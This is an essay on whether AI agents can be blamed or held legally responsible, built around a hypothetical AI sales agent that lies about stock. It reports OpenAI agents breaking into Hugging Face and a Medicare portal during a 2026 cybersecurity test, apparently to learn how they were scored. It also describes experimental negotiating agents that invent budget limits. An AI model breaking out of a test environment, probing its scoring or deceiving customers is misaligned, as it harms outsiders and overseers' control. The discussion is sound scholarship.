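The missing desire must also explain the act. Crops can fail because the rains didn't come, since the rains could easily have come. But it would be absurd to say that the crops failed because aliens didn't give eternal life to everything on Earth, even though that would have saved them, because such a gift was never likely. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber could easily have had a desire not to kill people, because its designers could have given it one, and that it would then have stopped. A dog could not easily have had a desire that sophisticated, so the argument does not make dogs blameworthy. The lying sales agent would be blameworthy,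 because it had no desire to tell the truth and would have been honest if it had.

This kind of blame consists of a bad opinion of the agent and disapproval of what it did. It doesn't involve anger or justify punishment. Altehenger and colleagues think it still serves a purpose, because people can use it to protest, show which norms they stand by, and start a conversation with others about what happened.

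Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that because engineers give robots their goals, robots are like people whom someone has manipulated into doing wrong. Altehenger and colleagues reply that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so. This seems right about ruthlessness, but their account of missing desires draws attention back to the engineers. Tesber could easily have cared about the man in the lane only because its designers could easily have made it care, and the easier that was, the worse it reflects on them that they didn't. Altehenger and colleagues allow that the designers may be blameworthy too. But a critic could accept their account of Tesber's desires and still think that disapproval of the taxi is really disapproval of its makers.

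### The case for the objective attitude

Tollon argues that AI systems are exempt from responsibility in all three senses. They are not responsible in the attributability sense because they don't care about anything, and whatever values they seem to stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. They are not answerable because they can at most explain technically how an output came about, not justify it. They are not accountable because they can't weigh other people's interests or take the point of view of someone they have harmed. Someone whose phone crashes just as she is buying running shoes may well be angry with it for frustrating her plan, but it would be absurd for her to want revenge on it.

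The customer loses little of practical value by adopting this view. She can stop trusting the sales agent without resenting it, and the firm can retrain the agent or take it out of service. The four versions of the Friday message would still require different repairs.

Tollon's premises are less secure than this conclusion suggests. The claim about caring depends on where a system's values came from, which Altehenger and colleagues consider irrelevant. The claim about justification dates from 2022, and language models now defend their statements and sometimes withdraw them in response to good objections. Tollon could say that this only imitates judgement, but would need to argue for that. How a system can respond to an objection is at least partly an empirical question.

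### Whether blame requires consciousness

Carissa Véliz gives a reason for exempting AI systems from blame however well they argue. She calls algorithms "moral zombies" and holds that without sentience, the capacity to feel, they can't be autonomous or respond to moral reasons. On her view, moral agents have to feel the force of the reasons they act on. A clerk who thinks about the customer's wasted weekend knows what disappointment is like, and this seems to be part of understanding why he shouldn't cause it. A system that has never felt anything might sort outcomes into good and bad without fully understanding why the bad ones should be avoided.

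Semler argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. Semler takes four capacities that a moral agent plausibly needs and tries to show that each can work without feeling.

| Capacity | Why Semler thinks it needs no feeling |
|---|---|
| Acting intentionally | Drivers often brake without noticing, and believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything |
| Having moral concepts | Someone who has never lost anyone can still have the concept of grief |
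| Responding to moral reasons | People can follow their reasoning when they feel no pull, or when a feeling pulls them the wrong way |
| Understanding why something is wrong | Teachers judge whether a student understands by her answers, and the feeling of understanding is often mistaken |

Semler thinks Véliz mistakes a usual feature of people's moral decisions for a necessary one. If we learned that a thoughtful adult's decisions had never involved any feeling, we would not conclude that she had been ignoring reasons all along.

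Nearly all of Semler's examples concern conscious people. They show that a conscious person can exercise each of the four capacities on some occasions without feeling anything, but they give weaker support to the claim that a being could have all four without ever having felt anything. Semler points out that people understand the moral importance of much that they have never experienced, such as being a refugee, but they may do so by drawing on fear and loss that they have known. Likewise, someone who has never grieved has probably been sad and has missed somebody.

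Even if Semler is right, few AI systems would be blameworthy. In January 2025, Semler concluded that existing systems lacked mental states and had very little of the moral competence that responsibility requires. Research published since then on internal representations weakens the claim about mental states more than the claim about moral competence. Semler also accepts that some forms of responsibility may need consciousness. Accountability is probably one of them, since a sanction can hardly matter to a system if nothing else does.

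### Fleig-Goldstein's test of commitment

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a way to tell whether a system is accountable without first settling what it believes or whether it is conscious. On this proposal, a system is accountable under a norm if it is committed to the norm strongly enough. Commitment shows in "meta-reflection", the capacity to change one's strategy suitably when one's own limits change. Obedience is not the test, because people can lapse despite being committed, or comply without commitment because they have never found it hard.

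Meta-reflection depends on a standard of rationality that allows for limits on resources such as memory, time, energy and information. A strategy is "resource-rational" if no other strategy open to a system with the same limits would serve the goal better. For example, a chess program that can look five moves ahead might use the best rule of thumb for that depth. If its makers then let it look fifty moves ahead and it keeps the same rule, it is no longer resource-rational. A system has meta-reflection towards a goal to the extent that it stays resource-rational when its limits tighten or loosen.

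Suppose the norm is to give customers accurate information about stock. The firm gives the agent 1 point for each true answer, 0 for saying it will have to check and ring back, and −3 for each false answer. Customers ask 100 questions, 70 about fast-selling parts and 30 about slow-selling ones. Normally the agent looks up every part and scores 100. The firm now allows it only 40 lookups. The agent still has last week's stock figures, which are right 60 per cent of the time for fast-selling parts and 95 per cent of the time for slow-selling ones. An answer based on those figures is worth an average of 0.60 − (0.40 × 3) = −0.6 points for a fast-selling part and 0.95 − (0.05 × 3) = 0.8 points for a slow-selling one.

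| What the agent does with 40 lookups | Average score |
|---|---|
| Looks up the first 40 parts and answers the other 60 questions from last week's figures | About 29 |
| Looks up the first 40 parts and offers to ring back about the rest | 40 |
| Looks up 40 fast-selling parts, uses last week's figures for the slow-selling ones and offers to ring back about the rest | 64 |

The agent in the first row keeps answering everything and gives about 18 customers false information. The agent in the second row has adapted, but not as well as it could. Only the agent in the third row has stayed resource-rational. The firm should then restore the lookups, because an agent that kept deferring customers' questions would score 64 when it could score 100.

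The same method can measure how strong a commitment is. Fleig-Goldstein compares someone who gives up being vegan when she is hungry and has nothing else to eat with someone who stays vegan until she is starving on a desert island. The firm could test the sales agent by offering it a larger sale, having an angry customer insist that there must be seals, or telling it that nobody will check its answers. If one agent becomes inaccurate only when the sale is large, and another becomes inaccurate either when the sale is large or when the customer is angry, the first is more committed. If each becomes inaccurate only under a pressure that the other withstands, the method does not rank them.

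Some failures count against an agent more than others. Fleig-Goldstein imagines a driver who misses a change in the speed limit. If another car was overtaking dangerously at that moment, the driver has an excuse. If he was upset about work, he deserves a ticket. If he was drunk, and this keeps happening, he should lose his licence. Fleig-Goldstein suggests that these cases differ mainly in whether the driver could overcome the limitation that caused the failure. A limitation excuses an agent who can't reasonably overcome it, is forgivable if the agent can, and undermines the agent's competence if it prevents enough improvement. But an agent can't do much about a limitation that excuses it or one that undermines its competence. An AI sales agent with no memory of earlier conversations can't learn from last week's error. Whether this excuses the agent or undermines its competence must depend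 on something else, such as how much accuracy the job requires.

Fleig-Goldstein's proposal also implies that an agent that usually resists the temptation to lie, but gives in once, is committed to honesty and may be to blame for its lapse. An agent that lies whenever it benefits from lying, and never changes when someone corrects it, has no commitment to honesty and so isn't accountable for lying. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this and holds that we should exclude such an agent rather than blame it. Altehenger and colleagues hold that the same indifference to the truth makes the agent blameworthy in the attributability sense, so the two views could both be true. Yet most customers would resent the habitual liar more than the agent that lapsed once, and Fleig-Goldstein's account implies that they should resent it less.

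### Passing the test without caring

Fleig-Goldstein admits that some simple things would have weak commitments. A smart toaster would be committed to making toast if it found a way to work when unplugged and ordered bread when there was none. Even a stream that flows around rocks might count. Fleig-Goldstein denies that such weak commitments make anything responsible. But even a commitment so strong that no obstacle could defeat it would not seem to involve the toaster caring whether anyone got breakfast.

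Suppose engineers train the sales agent until it gets the best possible score under any limits they can devise. It might still be accurate only to earn points. Fleig-Goldstein discusses a similar system that recycles only to make people think it is virtuous, and says that it really is committed to recycling, though as a means to deceiving them. The firm could test the sales agent's motive by convincing it that scoring has stopped. If the agent then becomes careless, accuracy was only a means to points. If it stays accurate even when this hinders its other goals, it cares about accuracy in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense, or at least behaves exactly as if it did.

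The agent would still not have shown that it cares about customers in the sense that matters to Véliz, because no pattern of behaviour guarantees feeling. It might not even care in Strawson's sense. A customer wants the clerk to tell her the truth partly out of concern for her, and an agent could consistently aim for accurate stock figures without giving any weight to the people who ask for them. The firm would have to test separately whether the agent gives customers that weight, perhaps by seeing whether it warns a customer about a delay she hasn't asked about. Passing Fleig-Goldstein's test is therefore good evidence that people can depend on a system and that there is a point in correcting it, but weaker evidence that anyone could fairly resent it.

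### The responsibility gap

If the agent is exempt, the customer may find no person to blame. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People seem to be responsible only for what they can control and foresee. A system that learns can behave in ways that neither its designers nor its users could control or foresee. If the system can't be responsible either, nobody is responsible for the harm it does.

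Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that there are usually too many responsible people, not too few. On this view, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against such harm, even if she did nothing wrong. Kiener uses Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents can ask him what happened and what care he took, and he owes them an answer. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who can't take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize.

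In one of Kiener's examples, Carol wrote software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan fitted the car with tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car crashes, and neither fault alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both had a duty to guard against accidents, so both must answer for the whole crash. The same may be true of testers, regulators and safety consultants. But nobody can call all of these people to account, and it seems unfair to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer to answer for the harm. The parts firm could name a manager who will answer to customers for whatever its agent tells them.

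Some philosophers object that this is not genuine moral responsibility. Shoemaker, for example, denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement the driver made. Others will say that the gap concerned blame, so answerability without fault does not fill it. Kiener asks what blame would add once people reliably give those they have harmed an explanation, an acknowledgement and an assurance of better care. He allows that blame may still be right if the explanation reveals a fault.

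This reply is convincing for accidents but less convincing for lies. The manager and the engineers can answer for using and training the agent, but if the promise was a lie, the only reasons for it were the agent's. Even if everyone involved answers for their own part in the harm, the customer may never hear anyone answer for the lie itself.

### The 2026 incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI's agents also entered an Australian Medicare portal. People discussed the agents' motives, but they called on OpenAI to answer for the agents'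 actions. In September, the American senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company over the Hugging Face break-in.

METR's judgement about motive helped to explain the break-in. If the agents wanted the answers, guarding the answers better might prevent another attack. If they wanted to know how the scoring worked, they might do something similar in any test where the scoring was hidden, even one with no answers to steal. A finding about motive can therefore help people decide what to fix, whether or not they think the agents deserve blame.

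On METR's account, Hugging Face was not the point of the attack, so the break-in gives no sign that the agents bore it ill will. Human intruders without ill will would still have shown indifference, which Strawson thought people could also resent. The agents were indifferent in that sense only if they could have given weight to Hugging Face's interests, and evidence that they were curious about a scoring system doesn't settle whether they could.

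On Kiener's account, OpenAI owed Hugging Face an answer whatever the agents wanted, because it had set them to work and had a duty to keep them from harming outsiders. The agents' motive matters to whether OpenAI was also at fault, which depends partly on whether it should have expected agents under test to investigate how it was scoring them. An agent that believed Hugging Face's systems were part of the test would have had an excuse, if it could be blamed at all. OpenAI could not rely on that excuse, because it was responsible for keeping the agents within the test.

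## Intention and knowledge in law when a machine acts

The customer can sue the firm without first settling whether its agent deserves blame. The court will consider what the agent told her, what she could reasonably take it to mean and, for some claims, what somebody knew or intended. Law comes closer than any other institution to attributing mental states for their normative role alone, because a court will sometimes treat a person as having intended something regardless of what was in his mind.

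### Intent in contracts, crimes and companies

A famous example is the Virginia case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed to the buyer. Gervais and Nay cite the case in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) because the outcome did not depend on whether he had been joking.

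The same approach applies to the sales agent's promise. Two American statutes, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the E-SIGN Act, allow an "electronic agent" to form a contract even if no person reviews it. If the customer pays after reading that her seal will arrive on Friday, the promise probably binds the firm, whether the agent lied, relied on an outdated record or never checked. Even the garbled message may bind the firm, unless she could see that something had gone wrong. Contract law here resembles the town that judges by outcomes alone, except that a court considers what the words conveyed as well as the loss.

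Criminal courts usually need more than this. The Model Penal Code, an influential American model statute, ranks four kinds of culpability. Suppose a man burns down a shed and kills someone sleeping inside.

- He acts with *purpose* if he wants to kill the sleeper.
- He acts with *knowledge* if he only wants the insurance money but is practically certain that the sleeper will die.
- He is *reckless* if he knows that people often sleep there and lights the fire without looking.
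- He is *negligent* if the risk never occurs to him but would have occurred to a reasonable person.

A company has no mind, but courts convict companies of crimes that require intent or knowledge. They impute an employee's state of mind to the company, or add together what several employees knew. If one clerk knows that a batch of seals failed a pressure test and another knows that the batch went to a hospital, a court may find that the company knew it had sent faulty seals, although no single employee knew both facts.

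### Intent as a tool for allocating responsibility

Gervais and Nay conclude from such cases that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility and was never simply a description of someone's inner state. A court can therefore ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of a particular legal rule, without deciding whether the system really has intentions. The same conduct might then count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a prosecution.

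They separate this question of *attribution* from questions of *status* (whether an AI system is a legal person with rights and duties) and *governance* (arrangements such as insurance and regulation). On their view, a court can treat a sales agent's lie as intentional without making the agent a person, because the responsibility passes to the firm. Employers already answer for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, and a principal (the person or firm an agent acts for) generally bears the risk of misrepresentations the agent makes within its authority. A firm that gives its agent more discretion takes on more of this risk.

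Gervais and Nay compare this with the law on animals, which holds the keeper of a dangerous dog liable for its bites regardless of what the dog intended. Unlike a dog, an AI system pursues objectives that people chose, which gives a court a reason to connect the system's actions with the decisions of its makers and users.

### Experiments on persistence and negotiation

Courts often infer purpose from conduct, especially when someone finds a way around an obstacle. Gervais and Nay therefore tested whether AI agents find ways around obstacles.

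In the first experiment, the researchers told an agent to build a small web server that checks its users' identities. As it worked, they caused four kinds of failure: missing software, no permission to open files, a network port already in use, and corrupted settings. Across fifty trials, they varied the order and severity of these failures. The agent never switched to a different objective, even when it gave up, and it hardly ever repeated a command that had failed. It completed the task more often when all four failures occurred together than when the failures were mild, apparently because small repairs could not work and it had to start again with a new approach, such as another programming language. In some trials it abandoned, it had written complete code that the sabotaged computer could not run.

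In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. One had instructions to keep the cost down, stay flexible and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a set of tactics. All one hundred negotiations ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds, and the contracts contained terms that nobody had suggested. The agents also bluffed by opening with extreme figures, inventing budget ceilings and claiming cost constraints that their instructions did not mention.

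Gervais and Nay acknowledge that their experiments took place in controlled settings, don't represent all AI systems and tested only some aspects of autonomy. There are other reasons for caution. The agent in the first experiment had only one task, so its lack of drift is less impressive than it would be under competing pressures. An invented budget ceiling might be a lie or part of playing a buyer, since buyers usually have budgets. The coding tool Claude Code also designed much of the experimental set-up, ran the trials and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also means that an AI system helped to judge whether AI systems act purposefully.

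The results still matter to a firm that deploys such an agent, because anyone who has read them would find it harder to claim that nobody could have expected a negotiating agent to make things up.

### Five factors and the false promise

Gervais and Nay list five factors that a court should weigh before treating an AI system's conduct as intentional.

| Factor | What supports treating the conduct as intentional | The lying sales agent |
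|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses means that nobody specified | The firm told it to sell parts, and it came up with the false promise itself |
| Goal persistence | It changes its approach when it meets an obstacle but keeps its objective | When the customer doubted the promise, it cited a warehouse record listing three seals |
| Inducement of reliance | Its makers designed it to win trust | It speaks for the firm and gives a delivery date without hedging |
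| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted as it did | The log shows what it read and wrote, but not why it wrote "Friday" |
| Deployment context | The setting is dangerous or the users are vulnerable | The risk is low for most customers but high if a hospital needs the seal |

Only the first two factors describe how purposefully the agent behaved. The others are reasons for holding somebody responsible, and opacity is a strange reason to call an act intentional. If the firm installed better probes and showed that the agent had lied to close the sale, this would strengthen the evidence of intention but weaken the opacity factor. The factor makes more sense as an incentive for firms to keep good records, since Gervais and Nay suggest that courts may draw conclusions against a firm that controls a system and can't explain what the system did.

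The list also has no factor for what the agent took to be true. An agent that relied on an outdated record would score much the same as the liar on all five factors, because it too would choose its own words, cite a record listing three seals when challenged and speak confidently for the firm. The factors can help to show that the promise was the agent's own purposeful act, but a claim for fraud also requires that whoever made the statement knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. To establish this, the court would need the part of the log in which the agent read "none in stock".

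### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, assume that present AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. They worry that a firm could use a program to escape any rule that requires intent. They propose two remedies that the law has long applied to people and companies. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the court can instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

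They support this by arguing that the law makes liability depend on what a person really thought in order to protect liberty. American law lets a public figure win a defamation case only if the speaker knew that the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, because people might otherwise be afraid to join public debate. A program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence, but the firm behind it may withdraw a useful service for fear of being sued. Ayres and Balkin answer a similar worry about the interests of listeners by pointing out that a malicious speaker gets no protection just because people want to hear him.

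In one of Ayres and Balkin's examples, a user asks a language model to list someone's crimes and the model invents some. They would treat the model as a product that may have a defective design, and ask whether its makers tested it, filtered its output and warned users. They would not compare it to a careless journalist, because it does not research a subject before publishing. A person who publishes the list has her own intentions, so ordinary defamation law applies to her.

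Gervais and Nay cite this view as an example of "metaphysical denial", the position that AI systems can't have intentions, so responsibility must always lie with a human. The label exaggerates the disagreement, since both pairs of writers hold humans responsible and allow courts to impute intent. But they could reach different results in a fraud claim. Suppose a firm tested its AI agent thoroughly, told it never to promise parts without checking and monitored its conversations, yet the agent lied once to close a sale. On Gervais and Nay's approach, the lie can count as the firm's, just as a clerk's would, and the firm's care is no defence. If a court followed Ayres and Balkin and asked only whether the firm had acted reasonably, the firm would win. That result fits badly with their own principle that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI one, because the firm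 might well have been liable for a clerk's lie however well it had trained her.

The results could be reversed for a careless firm with an honest agent. If the firm let its stock records go out of date for months, replacing the knowledge requirement with a reasonableness test would let the customer win a claim that normally requires dishonesty. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, there would be no dishonest act to attribute, so she would have to claim for negligence, which often brings lower damages.

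In many cases the two views would agree. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a fourteen-year-old boy who became intensely attached to a chatbot and took his own life. The complaint alleged that the company had designed the chatbot to encourage long, intimate conversations and had not provided adequate safeguards when he spoke of suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case as one about protected speech, and in July it denied a request to certify an early appeal. Gervais and Nay emphasise that the court could consider the company's design choices and the foreseeable risk without deciding whether the chatbot had a mind. They also warn against reading too much into the ruling, which came before any trial of the facts. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the court would consider the same design choices.

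### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

Design choices help less when a case depends on what someone knew at a particular moment. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract.

Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords in April 2017 but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Its platform was left with few orders, and it wrongly classified two customers who had traded with borrowed currency as no longer able to cover their loans. The platform automatically used bitcoin to buy ether, another cryptocurrency, on their behalf at the best available price. Almost the only offers left came from the trading firm B2C2, whose software priced ether at about 10 bitcoin when it had too few other orders to work from. The market rate was about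 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party knows that the other is mistaken about one of its terms. A court may also set a contract aside if one party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the morning.

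The majority looked to the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of B2C2's software. The software was *deterministic*, which the court took to mean that it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what its programmer had set it to do. The court therefore asked whether Boonen, when he programmed the price of 10 bitcoin, knew or should have known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. It would also have considered anything that he or anyone else running the software learned before the trades. According to the evidence, he had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The majority also held that the buyers' mistake concerned how the platform would operate, not a term of the contracts, and it let the trades stand.

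Jonathan Mance dissented. Boonen had sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown" at 6.15 on the morning after the trades, so he had seen almost at once that something had gone badly wrong. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances. He thought the only sensible answer was that there had been a fundamental error, so he would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. In his view, computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and people who use them do not agree to be bound by every malfunction.

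### When nobody wrote the decisive step

The majority's rule works because someone chose the price of 10 bitcoin and could explain why. "Deterministic" can mean that a program always gives the same output for the same input, or that a person chose the output. A language model with the randomness in its output switched off may give the same reply to the same message every time, but nobody has chosen that reply.

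Suppose a supplier's website lists pump seals at £0.40 each instead of £40. A parts firm's AI purchasing agent writes in its working notes that the price must be an error, then immediately orders 500, paying £200 for goods worth £20,000. A human buyer who did this would know of the mistake, and the supplier could probably escape the contract. But no engineer or manager had thought about mispriced seals, so if the court considered only their knowledge, the contract would stand. Under that approach, a firm would be safer if its staff could predict less about their agent, because they would know less.

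Mance's test avoids this result, since any reasonable trader would see that £0.40 was an error. It would not help if the listed price were £34, which an outsider would take for a plausible discount, but the agent had read an email in which the supplier confirmed the price as £40. To catch this case, a court would have to attribute the agent's own knowledge to the firm, as Gervais and Nay's approach suggests. It would then need evidence of what the agent had registered and whether that guided its order, which the programmer's state of mind could not supply. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that "could be said to have a mind of its own".

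The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, treats the mental element as one of several difficulties, alongside causation and opacity. On causation, PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* notes that a defendant might say an output nobody predicted broke the chain between its conduct and the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, rejects this kind of defence, arguing that a harm does not become unforeseeable just because the system reached it by a novel or obscure route. A firm can foresee that an agent under pressure to sell may promise parts that don't exist, even if it can't foresee the exact words "It will arrive on Friday".

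The Law Commission makes no proposals for reform in its paper. It traces many of the problems to the fact that AI systems are not legal persons (MLex, *UK Law Commission highlights AI’s impact on law, potential remedies*, 2025). It raises the "perhaps radical" option of granting them legal personality, but says it is not clear that any present system is advanced enough (Legal Futures, *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*).

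Gervais and Nay oppose legal personality for AI systems, because a court can't usefully fine or shame a program and the people who control it could hide behind it. Their alternative needs a human or a company to whom the court can attribute the program's conduct, and there may not always be one. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan also thinks that personality is neither necessary nor sufficient. She observes that non-human legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question and replace, but an AI agent may act with no identifiable human responsible for it. Gervais and Nay note that several American states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. If a company run only by a program defrauded someone, there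 might be no human officer whose intention a court could impute to the company.

### Inferring intent and imputing it

Courts both impute and infer intent, and the claim that legal intent is a tool rather than a fact conflates the two. When a court *imputes* intent, it treats someone as having intended something whether or not he did, as with Zehmer's joke. When it *infers* intent, it uses conduct as evidence of an intention that may not exist. If a man climbs a fence at night with a crowbar, a jury may infer that he meant to steal, but he can try to show that he was rescuing his cat.

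Gervais and Nay use *Morissette v. United States* (1952) to illustrate how courts construct intent, but the case fits the second description better. Morissette took spent bomb casings from a government range and said he thought they had been abandoned. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether he really intended to steal. Juries have to infer intention from circumstantial evidence because they can't look inside a defendant's mind, but that doesn't make the intention a fiction.

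Gervais and Nay's own experiments raise the same difficulty. If treating conduct as intentional were only a matter of policy, it would be unclear why it matters whether an agent keeps its objective when its tools fail. Persistence matters because it is evidence that a goal guided the agent's conduct. Gervais and Nay can reply that they need only this fact, and deny only that it must involve consciousness. That position is reasonable and close to Dennett's, but it gives the agent's intention an explanatory role as well as a normative one.

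Contract law can do without that explanatory fact because its main purpose is to let people rely on one another's words. Gervais and Nay accept that punishment is different, and they reject convicting an AI system, arguing that it can't be deterred or ashamed. They focus instead on the people who deploy it. A manager is reckless if he knows that his AI agent is likely to deceive customers in a dangerous setting and uses it anyway. If he avoids testing it so that he won't find out, a court may treat him as having known. They also suggest making it an offence to expose people to unjustifiable danger, whether or not any particular harm follows. All three proposals depend largely on what a human was aware of or deliberately avoided learning.

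Imputing the agent's intention to the manager would be much harder to defend. He would go to prison for a lie he neither told nor knew about, and the punishment could not express condemnation of a choice he had made. Fining the company is easier to justify, because its directors can respond by testing their agents better. But a legislature that wanted only better testing could make firms pay for every false promise, without classifying any as intentional. That classification is useful if firms are to pay more when their agents lie than when their agents make honest mistakes, and a court must then determine which the agent did.
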